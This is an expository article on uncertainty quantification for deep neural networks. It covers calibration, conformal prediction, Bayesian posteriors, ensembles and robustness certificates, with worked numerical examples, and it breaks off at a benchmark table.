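# Confidence intervals and provable robustness guarantees for deep neural networks

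## What it would mean for a neural network to come with error bounds

A deep neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, which a computer sets by fitting the function to examples. These networks recognize images, forecast prices and write text. A network returns an answer to any input, but usually without a proven limit on how far the answer may be from the truth or a proven statement of how much the input could change before the answer changed. Researchers in statistics, machine learning and program verification have developed guarantees of one kind or the other, under names such as confidence intervals, calibration and provable robustness.

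Researchers have long complained that such guarantees are missing. "We have to have error bars around all our predictions," the Berkeley statistician and computer scientist Michael Jordan told Gomes in *Machine-Learning Maestro Michael Jordan on the Delusions of Big Data* (October 2014). He added that much of the machine learning literature lacked them and that the tools would take decades to get right. Eleven years later, *Calibrated and uncertain?* (Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser, 2025) still found a "lack of theoretical justification and widespread disagreement on fundamental terms" in the field. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lists both calibrating uncertainty and verifying networks as research gaps. Some of the disagreement over terms goes away once it is clear what a network is and which quantity a given guarantee covers.

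### A network, its weights and its training

A neural network is built from neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by constants called weights, adds the products and one further constant, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. The most common such function, the ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Many neurons side by side form a layer, and a deep network stacks layers so that the outputs of one become the inputs of the next. The whole network is a function f(x, θ) that depends on both the input x and the list of all the weights θ.

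This section uses two example networks. The first is a classifier that labels a photograph "cat" or "dog". Its last layer produces one number for each class, and a formula called the softmax turns them into positive scores that add up to one, say 0.9 for cat and 0.1 for dog. The second is a regression network that takes the floor area, age and location of a house and returns a single number, the expected sale price.

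Training needs a dataset of inputs with known answers, and a loss, which is a formula that measures how bad the network's outputs are on that dataset. For prices, the loss can be the squared difference between the output and the true price. For the classifier, it is normally the negative logarithm of the score the network gave the right class. The training program starts from random weights, calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, and moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this many thousands of times on small batches of the data. The result is one list of weights and therefore one function, defined for every possible input. As Miani (2026) points out in *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong*, a network trained on cats and dogs will return some value even for a picture of a pizza.

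### Four guarantees that are easy to confuse

| Guarantee | What it states | Random | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction interval | The range contains the sale price of the next house, with probability 95% | The calibration data, the next house and its price | The trained network |
| Confidence interval for the average outcome | The range captures the average price of all houses with these features, in 95% of repetitions | The training data and the random choices made in training | The features and the unknown average |
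| Bound on average error | The network misclassifies at most 6% of all photographs, with 95% confidence | The sample of photographs, and the network too if the same sample trained it | The population of photographs |
| Robustness certificate | No change to this photograph below a stated size turns "cat" into "dog" | Nothing, in the basic form | The network, the photograph and the size of the change |

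The interval for an average can be much narrower than the interval for a single outcome. Suppose that houses with the same floor area, age and location sell for 300,000 on average, with a standard deviation of 40,000, because kitchens differ and buyers haggle. From 400 such sales, a statistician can estimate the average to within about ±3,900. If prices follow a normal curve, the next sale has a 95% chance of falling within about ±78,000 of the average, and only about an 8% chance of falling within ±3,900. With 40,000 sales, the interval for the average shrinks to about ±390, but the range for the next sale stays the same.

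In a confidence interval, the average is a fixed number and the data are one draw among many possible ones. Bayesian statisticians instead hold the observed data fixed and describe the unknown average by a probability distribution. They choose a distribution before seeing the data, called the prior, and then use the data to update it. A range that holds 95% of the updated distribution is a 95% credible interval. This interval depends on the prior, and does so heavily when there is little data. Grefsrud and colleagues work through the smallest case, a single observation from class 1. With a flat prior, the probability that the next case is also from class 1 is two thirds. With the Haldane prior, another standard choice, the same observation gives probability 1 with zero variance.

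A robustness certificate concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has changed slightly to make the network answer wrongly. A change too small to see can have a large effect because it adds up over many numbers. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, each between 0 and 1. Suppose a classifier only multiplies each number by a weight, typically of size 0.01, and adds the results. An attacker who shifts every number by 0.005, up or down according to the sign of its weight, moves the total by about 7.5, enough to put "cat" 4.5 points behind when it had been 3 points ahead. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel and move the total by about 0.02. Real networks are more complicated, but a ReLU network behaves exactly like a simple sum in a small region around almost every input, so the same arithmetic applies over short distances.

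A low average error does not protect a network against attack, because test photographs almost never contain the specific pattern of pixel changes that makes it fail. A certificate is a proof, computed by a program from the network's weights, that no pattern of changes up to a stated size will alter the network's answer. It does not show that the answer is correct, so a network that mistakes a dog for a cat may be certified to give the same wrong answer under all of those changes.

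### What a test set already gives

Average error is easy to bound with fresh data. Suppose the finished cat-and-dog network correctly labels 95% of 10,000 photographs that played no part in its training. The standard error of that share is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 10,000), or 0.22 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, or about ±0.43 points, from 94.57% to 95.43%. The formula doesn't depend on the number of weights or anything else inside the network. It does require that the network stay unchanged and that the test photographs come independently from the same source as those the network will meet in use. Bounding the same average error from the training data is harder, and methods for doing so are called generalization bounds.

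The interval does not bound the chance of error on a particular photograph. Suppose the network classifies all 9,500 sharp test photographs correctly and all 500 blurred ones incorrectly. Its accuracy is 95% and the interval is valid, but anyone who submits a blurred photograph gets a wrong answer.

Counting errors also requires many more test cases when errors must be very rare. In the National Academies' *Making machine learning safer in high stakes settings*, George Pappas, who chaired the committee behind the Academies' study, notes that machine learning researchers may be content with 95 or 97% accuracy, whereas safety-critical systems call for error rates around one in a billion. Showing by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that a network meets that standard would take about three billion fresh cases with no errors.

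### Why a score of 0.9 is not a 90% chance of being right

The classifier's scores look like probabilities because the softmax makes them positive and add up to one. The formula doesn't take into account how often the network is right. For instance, doubling all the constants in the last layer leaves every answer unchanged but turns a score of 0.88 into 0.98.

A network's score can be read as a probability if it is calibrated, meaning that about 80 of every 100 answers with a score of 0.8 are correct, and likewise at every other score. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) made it widely known that neural networks can lack this property. The average score nearly matched the accuracy in a small five-layer network of an older design, but was well above it in a 110-layer network. Their explanation is that once a large network classifies almost all its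 training cases correctly, training can continue to lower the loss by raising the scores. Raising the score of a correct answer from 0.9 to 0.99, for example, reduces its loss from 0.105 to 0.010. In one of their runs, the loss on test data rose during this phase while test error fell from 29% to 27%, so the network became more accurate while its probabilities became less reliable.

That finding no longer describes every network. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that the newest image classifiers of that year were among the best calibrated. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found the opposite error in a later generation, whose scores are too low on familiar data. ConvNeXt, one of these networks, classified 86.2% of images correctly, with an average gap of 9.4 percentage points between score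 and accuracy. Dividing the numbers that enter the softmax by a single constant, fitted on held-out data, cut the gap to 1.6 points.

Language models can also state their confidence in words, which differs from an output score and has its own errors. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found an average stated confidence of 88% across 11 models, against 79% correct answers, with too much confidence on hard tests and too little on easy ones. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) found a far larger gap when OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra estimated its chances on open conjectures in geometry and then attempted them. On the 87 problems that counted, its mean estimate was 61.7%, but it solved only nine, or 10.3% (95% confidence interval 5.5% to 18.5%). The model had kept only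 problems it rated at 50% or better, which favours overestimates. Several problems also shared a method of proof, so the interval, which assumes independent cases, is probably too narrow. Neither effect comes close to explaining a gap of 50 percentage points. The estimates were still informative, since a solved problem had the higher estimate in about 71% of comparisons with an unsolved one.

Calibration can come with a proof. *PAC Confidence Predictions for Deep Neural Network Classifiers* describes a method that sorts cases into bins by score and computes an exact version of the test-set interval for the accuracy in each bin. The result still applies to a group of cases with similar scores. A calibrated score may also be nearly useless. For example, if half of all photographs show cats, a network that always answers "cat, 0.5" is perfectly calibrated.

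### Noise in the data and ignorance of the right model

A classifier can give a photograph a score of 0.5 for "cat" for two reasons. The training data may contain a thousand similar photographs, half labelled "cat" and half "dog" because the animal is too far away to identify, or they may contain nothing like it. Statisticians call noise in the data aleatoric uncertainty and ignorance of the right model epistemic uncertainty. Adding more photographs of the same kind reduces only epistemic uncertainty.

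For a two-class problem with a flat prior and N similar cases, Grefsrud and colleagues give the variance of the class probability as m(1 − m)/(N + 3), where m is its mean. A network that outputs only m gives 0.5 both when there are no similar cases and when there are a thousand, evenly split between the two classes. The 95% credible interval runs from 0.025 to 0.975 with no cases, but from about 0.47 to 0.53 with a thousand.

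Good calibration doesn't guarantee that a network will be uncertain about unfamiliar inputs either, because calibration is measured on test cases that resemble the training data. Grefsrud and colleagues tried six methods on synthetic data, four of them based on neural networks. All six were reasonably well calibrated on the test sets, but none of the four neural network methods reliably became more uncertain far from the training data. The study covers only three small datasets, so it shows that this failure happens but not how common it is.

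Whether variation counts as noise or ignorance also depends on the features and the class of models, which is why Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the split a modelling convention. In the house example, differences between kitchens are noise for a network that receives only floor area, age and location. If it also received photographs of the interior, it could learn to account for some of that noise.

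### Why the textbook formulas fail

For a straight line fitted to a few hundred points, standard formulas give an interval for the average outcome at any input, and adding the variance of the noise turns it into a prediction interval. The method extends to nonlinear models with many parameters. The Fisher information matrix measures how sharply the fit to the data worsens as the parameters move away from their best values. Inverting it gives the uncertainty of the parameters, which is then carried through to the output. A neural network is also a nonlinear model with many parameters, but the method breaks down for it in three places.

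Networks often have more weights than training cases. A network that predicts house prices, for example, might have a million weights and be trained on 50,000 sales. Its fitted weights can then move in at least 950,000 independent directions without changing, to a first approximation, any of the 50,000 fitted prices. Many of these moves do change the predicted price of a house outside the data, so the sales do not determine that price. The matrix estimated from the sales has no inverse, so the formula gives no finite answer. The older bounds on average error fail for the same reason. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) explains that they grow roughly with the number of weights divided by the number of training cases, and calls them void when weights outnumber cases.

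Another problem, which more data would not fix, is that many settings of the weights give exactly the same function. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change the output, so a layer of 20 neurons has about 2.4 billion billion equivalent orderings. Isolated copies like these would be harmless, since an analyst could study one and ignore the rest, but continuous families of equivalent settings are worse. Chatterjee and Sudijono (2025), in *Non-identifiability distinguishes Neural Networks among Parametric Models*, give an example with four constants, γ + δ·s(α + βx), where s is the S-shaped logistic curve. Setting γ to ½ and δ to 0 makes the output ½ for every input, whatever α and β are. Even unlimited data could not then determine α and β or make the Fisher matrix invertible at such points. Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning is Singular,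 and That's Good*, conclude that "classical statistical inference cannot be applied to such models". This ambiguity also has an advantage. Chatterjee and Sudijono prove that the best-fitting network always picks up some of the relationship between input and outcome if there is any, while most smooth models without this ambiguity miss some relationships entirely.

The textbook derivation also assumes that the fitted constants are at the one best value, but a training run starts from random weights, takes the data in random order and often stops before the loss reaches its minimum. Two runs on the same data with different random seeds, the numbers that start the computer's random number generator, end in different weights and can give different answers for the same photograph. The textbook formula accounts for variation due to the choice of data but not for variation due to the choice of seed.

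All three failures concern the weights, which few users of a network care about. In *Uncertainty for Neural Networks, and Other Large Complicated Models*, a notebook page last updated in February 2026, a statistician asks only for uncertainty in the predictions because "all parameters are nuisance parameters", quantities an analyst must account for but is not interested in. For applications, the page suggests starting with conformal prediction, which builds its intervals from the network's errors on cases outside its training data, without examining the weights.

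## Intervals that ignore how the network works: conformal prediction

Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and Vladimir Vapnik published an early form of conformal prediction in 1998. In 2002 Harris Papadopoulos, Vovk and colleagues introduced split conformal prediction, the variant that suits neural networks best because it requires only one training run. Statisticians including Emmanuel Candès, Rina Foygel Barber, Anastasios Angelopoulos and Stephen Bates have since developed the method further.

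In *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) hold that a valid interval requires no theory of the network. They observe that researchers have mostly been unable to analyze modern learning algorithms directly. They treat the trained network as a given function, whether it predicts well or badly, and derive the interval's guarantee from the ranking of the network's errors.

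### An interval for a house price

Take the network that predicts house prices, already trained, and 99 sales that played no part in its training. Split conformal prediction turns them into a 90% prediction interval as follows:

1. Run the network on each of the 99 houses and record the distance between its output and the actual price. This number is the conformal score of the sale. A larger score means a worse fit.
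2. Sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest as the cutoff. Say it is 70,000.
3. For a new house, report the network's output plus or minus 70,000. An output of 310,000 becomes the interval from 240,000 to 380,000.

For n calibration cases and an error level α, the cutoff is the score at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, in the list sorted from smallest to largest. With 99 cases and a 10% error level, the cutoff is the 90th smallest score, because 0.9 × 100 = 90. With eight cases, the position is 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, which rounds up to 9. There is no ninth score, so the method returns an infinitely wide interval.

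The sales must be ones the network wasn't trained on, because a network usually fits its training cases better than new ones. A cutoff computed from training errors would be too small.

### Why the interval contains the price 90% of the time

The proof requires the 99 calibration sales and the new sale to be exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. If the new price were known, the new sale would have a score too, making 100 scores in all. If no two scores are equal, the new sale's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100.

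The interval contains the true price exactly when the new score is no larger than the cutoff, which is the 90th smallest calibration score. This holds when the new score is among the 90 smallest of the 100 scores, because at most 89 calibration scores are then smaller than it. At any higher rank, at least 90 calibration scores are smaller, so the new score exceeds the cutoff. Since all 100 ranks are equally likely, the interval has 90% coverage.

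In general, coverage is at least 1 − α and at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), or between 90% and 91% for 99 cases. It is exactly 90% here because 0.9 × (99 + 1) is a whole number. With 100 cases, the cutoff rounds up to the 91st score, and coverage becomes 91/101, or 90.1%. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) states that the upper limit requires scores without ties. Ties can only raise coverage, so the lower limit holds either way.

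The proof does not depend on the network's weights, its training or the distribution of house prices. It also holds for any number of calibration cases, whereas many statistical formulas become accurate only as the amount of data grows.

Setting sales aside for calibration leaves fewer for training. The original method, full conformal prediction, avoids this loss. For every candidate price, it adds the new house at that price to the training data, retrains the model and keeps the price if the new house's error is not unusually large compared with the others. A similar rank argument applies, but retraining a deep network for every candidate price of every house is rarely practical.

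### Sets of labels

For a classifier, the conformal score can be one minus the softmax score of the correct label. If the 90th smallest of 99 conformal scores is 0.7, the prediction set for a new photograph contains every label with a softmax score of at least 0.3. A photograph with softmax scores of 0.5 for wolf, 0.4 for dog and 0.1 for fox gets the set {wolf, dog}, and one with 0.9 for wolf gets {wolf}. The softmax scores don't have to be calibrated, because the proof uses only the ranks of the conformal scores.

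Sets can be empty. The cat-and-dog network from the opening section is right 95% of the time, so the correct label scores below 0.5 in only about 5% of cases. With a 90% target, the threshold is then usually above 0.5, so a photograph scored 0.52 to 0.48 may get no label.

Single-label sets can be wrong more than 10% of the time even when overall coverage is 90%, and *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) warns against treating them as answers that are 90% reliable. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 photographs get one label each and the other 500 get every possible label. The sets in the second group always contain the correct label, so overall coverage is still 90% if 100 of the single labels are wrong. A user who acts only on single labels would then be right 80% of the time.

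### A poor network gets valid but useless sets

A network that scored 100 labels at random would also reach 90% coverage, but its sets would contain about 90 labels on average. Real networks produce smaller sets, which tend to shrink as accuracy improves. Set size also depends heavily on the required coverage.

Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)*, measured set sizes on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. With a 56-layer network and a standard conformal score, the sets contained an average of 3.17 labels at 90% coverage, 6.91 at 95% and 25.79 at 99%. Measured coverage matched the target each time, so the 99% sets were valid, but on average they included about a quarter of the classes.

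A better conformal score can shrink the prediction sets without changing the network. Akhavan Attar and colleagues rescaled the score with a quantity that is computed from the network's outputs before the softmax and tends to be lower for unfamiliar or difficult images. On CIFAR-100, the average size of the 99% sets fell from 25.79 labels to 22.90, which is still far too large for most uses.

### Intervals that widen where prices vary more

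The price interval above is ±70,000 for every house, whether a standard flat or an unusual villa. *Conformalized Quantile Regression* (Romano, Patterson and Candès, 2019) lets the width vary by training a network to output two prices instead of one, estimates of the 5th and 95th percentiles of the price for a house with the given features.

This requires a different loss. For the 95th percentile, the loss is 0.95 times the difference between the true price and the output when the price is higher, and 0.05 times the difference when it is lower. The average loss is lowest when about 5% of prices lie above the output. For the 5th percentile, the two weights are swapped.

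The two outputs already form an interval, but it has no guarantee. Romano and colleagues found in experiments that such intervals can contain the true value substantially less often than intended. The conformal step corrects this. The score of a calibration sale is now the distance by which its price falls outside the network's interval or, if the price falls inside, the negative of the distance to the nearer end. The cutoff is again the 90th smallest of 99 scores, and the method moves both ends of every new interval outward by that amount. With a cutoff of 12,000, an interval from 250,000 to 350,000 becomes 238,000 to 362,000. A negative cutoff shrinks the intervals. The rank argument still applies because only the score has changed.

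On simulated data whose spread varied across inputs, ordinary split conformal intervals at the 90% level were 2.91 units long everywhere. Dividing each error by an estimate of its typical local size reduced the average length to 2.86, and conformalized quantile regression reduced it to 1.99. All three methods covered between 91% and 92% of test cases. The models were random forests, but the procedure is the same for a network.

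The correction is still one number for all houses. If the network's intervals are too narrow for villas and too wide for flats, coverage can be 90% overall and much lower for villas. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, a method can guarantee coverage at every value of a continuous feature only if its intervals are uselessly wide.

### Controlling errors other than a miss

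Some errors are a matter of degree. A network that marks a tumour in a scan may find most of it but miss the edge, and a doctor will want to limit the share it misses. Conformal risk control extends conformal prediction to errors of this kind. *Conditional Conformal Risk Adaptation* (2025) describes the procedure for networks that mark pixels.

The network gives each pixel a score, and the program marks all pixels above some threshold. Lowering the threshold marks more pixels and so misses less of the tumour. For each threshold, the program computes the missed share of the tumour in each of 99 calibration scans, adds up the shares, adds 1 and divides by 100. It then picks the highest threshold at which the result is at most 10%. The added 1 counts the tumour in the new scan as entirely missed. At the chosen threshold, the 99 shares add up to at most 9, an average of at most 9.1%. The expected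 missed share in the new scan is then at most 10%.

To see why, we can consider the highest threshold at which the average missed share over all 100 scans, including the new one, is at most 10%. Since the scans are exchangeable, the new scan's expected missed share at that threshold is also at most 10%. The actual procedure uses the worst case, a missed share of 100%, for the new scan, so it picks the same threshold or a lower one, and lowering the threshold cannot increase the missed share. Split conformal prediction is the special case in which every loss is 0 or 1. The procedure then allows at most nine misses among 99 cases, so at least 90 must be hits, and the cutoff is again the 90th smallest score.

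The last step of the argument fails for a loss that can rise as the threshold falls, such as the share of marked pixels that are healthy. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022), which introduced the method, proves that the expected loss can then come arbitrarily close to its maximum. One repair, which *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) describes in full, replaces each loss with the largest value it takes at the chosen threshold or any more cautious one. This restores the guarantee, but the results are useful only if the original loss was nearly monotone.

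*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) instead splits the proof into two parts. The first shows that a rule for choosing the threshold controls the risk if the rule is stable, which roughly means that adding one more case hardly changes the resulting loss. The second shows that the usual rule is stable whenever the loss is monotone. For other losses, proving stability in some other way also gives a guarantee.

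### The coverage of one calibration set

The guaranteed 90% is an average over both the next house and the draw of the 99 calibration sales. A company that calibrates once and keeps its cutoff has only one such draw, so its coverage may be above or below 90%. The usual guarantee controls only the mean of this coverage (*Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws*, 2026).

If the sales are independent draws from one distribution and the scores have no ties, the exact distribution of coverage around its mean is known. Replacing each score with the share of all possible sales that have a smaller score gives 99 independent draws from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. The coverage of the cutoff is the 90th smallest of these values, so it follows a Beta(90, 10) distribution, with mean 0.9 and variance 0.9 × 0.1 / (n + 2), where n is the number of sales. The standard deviation is about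 3 percentage points for 99 sales and about 1 point for 999, so a true coverage of 87% would not be unusual for a company with 99 sales.

This result requires more than exchangeability, and for full conformal prediction even independence is not enough. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct an artificial score for which average coverage meets the 90% target but coverage is zero for nearly 10% of large training sets.

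Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, study the problem for engineering models, where only a few resource-intensive simulations may be available for a single region of an aircraft. With 100 calibration cases and a 90% target, they find that about 46% of calibrated models have true coverage below 90%, and about 10% have true coverage below 86%.

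To fix this, they choose a minimum coverage and a confidence level, then use the Beta distribution to find a cutoff that achieves both. For 100 cases, a minimum of 90% and 95% confidence, the cutoff is the 96th smallest error instead of the 91st. This raises average coverage to 95% and, if the errors follow a normal curve, makes the interval about a fifth wider. The two cutoffs are nearly the same for large calibration sets. *Conformal Tradeoffs* (2026) also uses the Beta distribution to correct for small samples.

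*Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction* (2026) points out that checking coverage on test data adds its own noise. If the true coverage is 90%, the coverage measured on 100 test cases has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, so a result of 87% would not by itself indicate a fault.

### Binomial intervals for a classifier's confidence

Sangdon Park and colleagues also wanted guarantees for the calibration set at hand. *PAC Confidence Sets for Deep Neural Networks via Calibrated Prediction* (2020) provides them for sets of labels. But many users want a single label and a reliable estimate of how often such a label is right. *PAC Confidence Predictions for Deep Neural Network Classifiers* gives an interval for that accuracy.

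The method counts the correct answers in the calibration data for each bin of cases with similar scores. It then computes the Clopper–Pearson interval, which contains every accuracy that would make the observed count, or a more extreme one, reasonably probable. The interval uses the exact binomial distribution, so it is valid even for bins with few cases. For all 20 intervals to contain the true accuracies with 99% probability, each may fail with a probability of only 0.05%. At that level, a bin with 900 correct answers out of 1,000 would get an interval from roughly 86% to 93%.

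Park and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet with a 101-layer network, 20,000 calibration images and 10,000 test images. The measured accuracy fell inside the interval in every bin. They then used the intervals to speed up the network. A small branch a quarter of the way through classifies the easy images, and the remaining layers process the others. The full network's error rate was 22.32%, and they allowed the combination up to 2 percentage points more. Its error rate was 23.26%, and it needed 32% fewer arithmetic operations. Using each bin's average accuracy instead of the ends of its interval gave a faster combination, but its error rate of 24.54% exceeded the limit.

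The result holds only if new images come from the same distribution as the calibration images, and the paper explicitly excludes adversarial examples.

### The case for fresh data, and what it assumes

The rank argument treats the trained network as fixed and uses only its errors, so it still holds when surplus weights and random seeds make the textbook formulas fail. An analyst can calibrate a network without seeing its weights, as long as they can run it on 99 cases with known answers. When the owner replaces the network, the analyst repeats the calibration, which takes one run of the network per case.

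A bad network also does less harm with conformal prediction than with a method that relies on a model of the network. If that model is wrong, the interval may be narrow and miss the true value. With conformal prediction, large errors on the calibration data lead to a wide interval, so the user can see that the network is of little help.

Conformal prediction is also compatible with attempts to understand the network. Romano and colleagues note that their method can start from other deep learning methods for producing intervals and add a coverage guarantee. The intervals are valid without a theory of the network, though a better theory would make them shorter.

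The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which an analyst can break by accident. Suppose she has two networks, picks the one with smaller errors on the 99 sales, and uses the same 99 errors to compute the cutoff. The guarantee no longer holds, because she chose the network partly because it happened to do well on those sales. She needs fresh sales to compute the cutoff.

The analyst can sometimes ensure exchangeability by sampling at random. If she draws 100 sales at random from last year's register, uses 99 for calibration and predicts the price of the remaining one, the sales are exchangeable regardless of what happened in the housing market that year. But a house that comes up for sale next year is not a random draw from that register. To apply the guarantee to it, she has to assume that the network's errors will have the same distribution as last year, and she cannot check that assumption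 using the 99 old errors.

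## Error bars from a probability distribution over networks

A conformal interval's width comes from a network's past errors, while Bayesian methods derive it from the range of networks that fit the data. Many settings of the weights fit the same 50,000 house sales about equally well. The more their predictions for a new house differ, the less precisely the sales data determine the average price of such houses. A Bayesian error bar combines this disagreement with the ordinary noise in prices.

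Gillis and Trappenberg trace the approach to David MacKay in 1992 and Radford Neal in 1995. Yarin Gal, Andrew Gordon Wilson and others later adapted it to larger networks.

### Bayes' rule over weights

The analyst first chooses a prior p(θ) over the weights. A common choice makes every weight an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The analyst also needs a noise model p(y | x, θ), which gives the probability of each outcome y for an input x if θ were the right weights. For house prices, this can be a normal curve centred on the network's output. After n sales, Bayes' rule gives the updated distribution, called the posterior:

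p(θ | D) ∝ p(θ) × p(y₁ | x₁, θ) × … × p(yₙ | xₙ, θ)

Suppose only two networks are possible, A and B, each with prior probability ½, and that prices vary around the right network's output with a standard deviation of 40,000. A house sells for 300,000, exactly as A predicted, while B predicted 340,000. This price is 1.65 times as probable under A as under B, so A's probability rises to 62%. After ten such sales, it is 99.3%.

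If the training loss is the negative logarithm of these probabilities, a network with a low loss makes the data probable. Ordinary training looks for one such network. The Bayesian calculation keeps all of them and averages their predictions, weighted by the posterior:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

In practice, a program samples several networks from the posterior and takes the unweighted average of their predicted distributions, as Simeone and Romano (2025) describe in *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI*.

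### Splitting the variance into noise and disagreement

Suppose network k predicts a price μₖ with noise variance σₖ², and μ̄ is the average prediction. The variance of the averaged distribution is then

average of σₖ² + average of (μₖ − μ̄)²

The first term is noise, or aleatoric uncertainty, and the second is disagreement between the networks, which measures epistemic uncertainty. Suppose five networks all estimate a noise standard deviation of 40,000. For a standard flat, they predict 297,000, 298,000, 300,000, 302,000 and 303,000. With prices in thousands, the noise term is 1,600 and the disagreement term is only 5.2, so the total standard deviation is 40,100. For an unusual villa, they predict 250,000, 280,000, 310,000, 310,000 and 350,000. The average is still 300,000, but the disagreement term is 1,120 and the total standard deviation is 52,200.

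For classifiers, Simeone and Romano measure disagreement with entropy, which is 1 bit for a fifty-fifty guess and 0 for certainty. They take the entropy of the averaged prediction and subtract the average entropy of the individual predictions. If every network gives a photograph a score of 0.5 for "cat", the difference is 0. If half of them give 0.99 and the other half 0.01, the average is still 0.5, but the difference is 0.92 bits. The measure can distinguish a blurred photograph of an animal from a photograph of an unfamiliar one if the prior and the noise model are right.

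### Long-run sampling

No formula gives the posterior of a realistic network, because the missing constant in Bayes' rule is an integral over all possible weights. The most faithful method is a random walk through the weights that visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. One simple version, the Langevin algorithm, repeats the step

θ ← θ + η ∇ log p(θ | D) + √(2η) ξ

where η is a small step size and ξ is a fresh list of random normal numbers. The middle term moves the weights towards higher posterior probability, much like a training step, and the noise keeps them from settling at one point. The walk must run long enough to reach the important regions, and nobody knows in advance how long that takes.

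Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues (2025), in *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles*, timed sampling on six regression datasets with a network of two hidden layers of 16 neurons each. On the slowest dataset, training an ensemble of ordinary networks took about 12 minutes. Sampling that started from these trained networks took another 153 minutes with the No-U-Turn Sampler, a standard automated method, and 20 minutes with their own sampler. On all six datasets, both samplers gave the held-out outcomes a higher probability than the ensemble alone did. The largest network they sampled had about 106,000 weights, whereas image classifiers often have tens of millions.

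### Bell curves in the space of weights

The Laplace approximation starts from one trained network and replaces the posterior with a normal distribution centered on that network's weights. The curvature of the loss sets the distribution's width. This is close to the textbook method in the opening section, which failed because the matrix had no inverse. Here the prior makes the matrix invertible by adding curvature in every direction, but in directions that the data leave undetermined, the width comes from the prior alone.

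The method needs only one training run, but the full matrix for a million weights has a trillion entries. Programs therefore simplify the matrix or apply the method only to the last layer.

Variational methods also use a simple distribution, usually an independent normal for each weight, but they fit it during training. They adjust each weight's mean and standard deviation to minimize the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the distribution is from the posterior. This doubles the number of trained constants. Independent normals also tend to understate the uncertainty because they cannot represent correlations between weights. If two weights each have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.9, the best independent fit gives each a standard deviation of only 0.44.

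### Dropout and deep ensembles

Dropout randomly switches off some of a network's neurons at each training step. Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani argued in 2016 that leaving it on after training approximates a Bayesian calculation. The program runs the same input through the network perhaps 50 times, with different neurons off each time, and treats the answers as coming from 50 different networks. This requires only one training run, but each prediction takes about 50 times as much computation.

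A deep ensemble consists of several networks that start from different random weights and train separately on the same data. Balaji Lakshminarayanan, Alexander Pritzel and Charles Blundell proposed it in 2017 as a simple alternative to Bayesian methods. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) gives typical training times for a network that predicts how a bumper beam deforms. The dropout version trained in about 2.6 hours, while the ten ensemble members took about an hour each on a faster chip.

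Separate training runs often end in different regions of good weights, but a single bell curve covers only one of these regions. Wilson and Pavel Izmailov combined the two ideas in 2020 by placing a bell curve around each of several trained networks. However, the members of a plain ensemble are not guaranteed to vary as much as networks drawn from the posterior. If they all make the same mistake, the ensemble's estimated uncertainty will be low.

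### Infinitely wide networks

The Bayesian calculation is exact in one limiting case, when the network is infinitely wide. If a network has one hidden layer of N neurons and its weights are drawn from the prior, with the variance of the output weights proportional to 1/N, then its output for any input is a sum of N independent random terms. By the central limit theorem, the outputs for any finite set of inputs become jointly normal as N grows. A random function with this property is called a Gaussian process. Neal proved this result in his 1995 thesis, and later researchers extended it to deep networks, including convolutional networks and transformers.

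A Gaussian process with mean zero is fully described by a covariance k(x, x′), which measures how strongly the outputs for x and x′ vary together. For data with normal noise of variance σ², the posterior at a new input x is also normal, with

mean = kᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y and variance = k(x, x) − kᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k

K contains the covariances between the training inputs, k contains those between x and the training inputs, y contains the observed outcomes, and I is the identity matrix. With a single training case, a prior variance of 1 at every input and σ² = 0.1, the posterior variance is 1 − k²/1.1. It is 0.18 for an input whose covariance with the training case is 0.95, and 0.99 for one whose covariance is 0.1. The formula gives wide error bars for inputs that have low covariance with the training data, and it requires no sampling.

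For 50,000 sales, however, K has 2.5 billion entries. The covariance also depends only on the network's design and the prior, so an infinitely wide network of this kind does not learn new features from the data as a finite one can. (Gradient descent on very wide networks leads to a different covariance, the neural tangent kernel.)

### Measured coverage

Deep ensembles did best in early benchmarks, including a 2019 comparison on data that differed increasingly from the training data. Gillis and Trappenberg still call them the gold standard, in a survey that mainly concerns classifiers. Recent measurements of coverage in regression do not support a fixed ranking of methods.

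In *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on five datasets, with up to 500 training cases and 50 random draws of each training set. The table shows how often the 90% intervals contained the outcome at the largest training size for each dataset.

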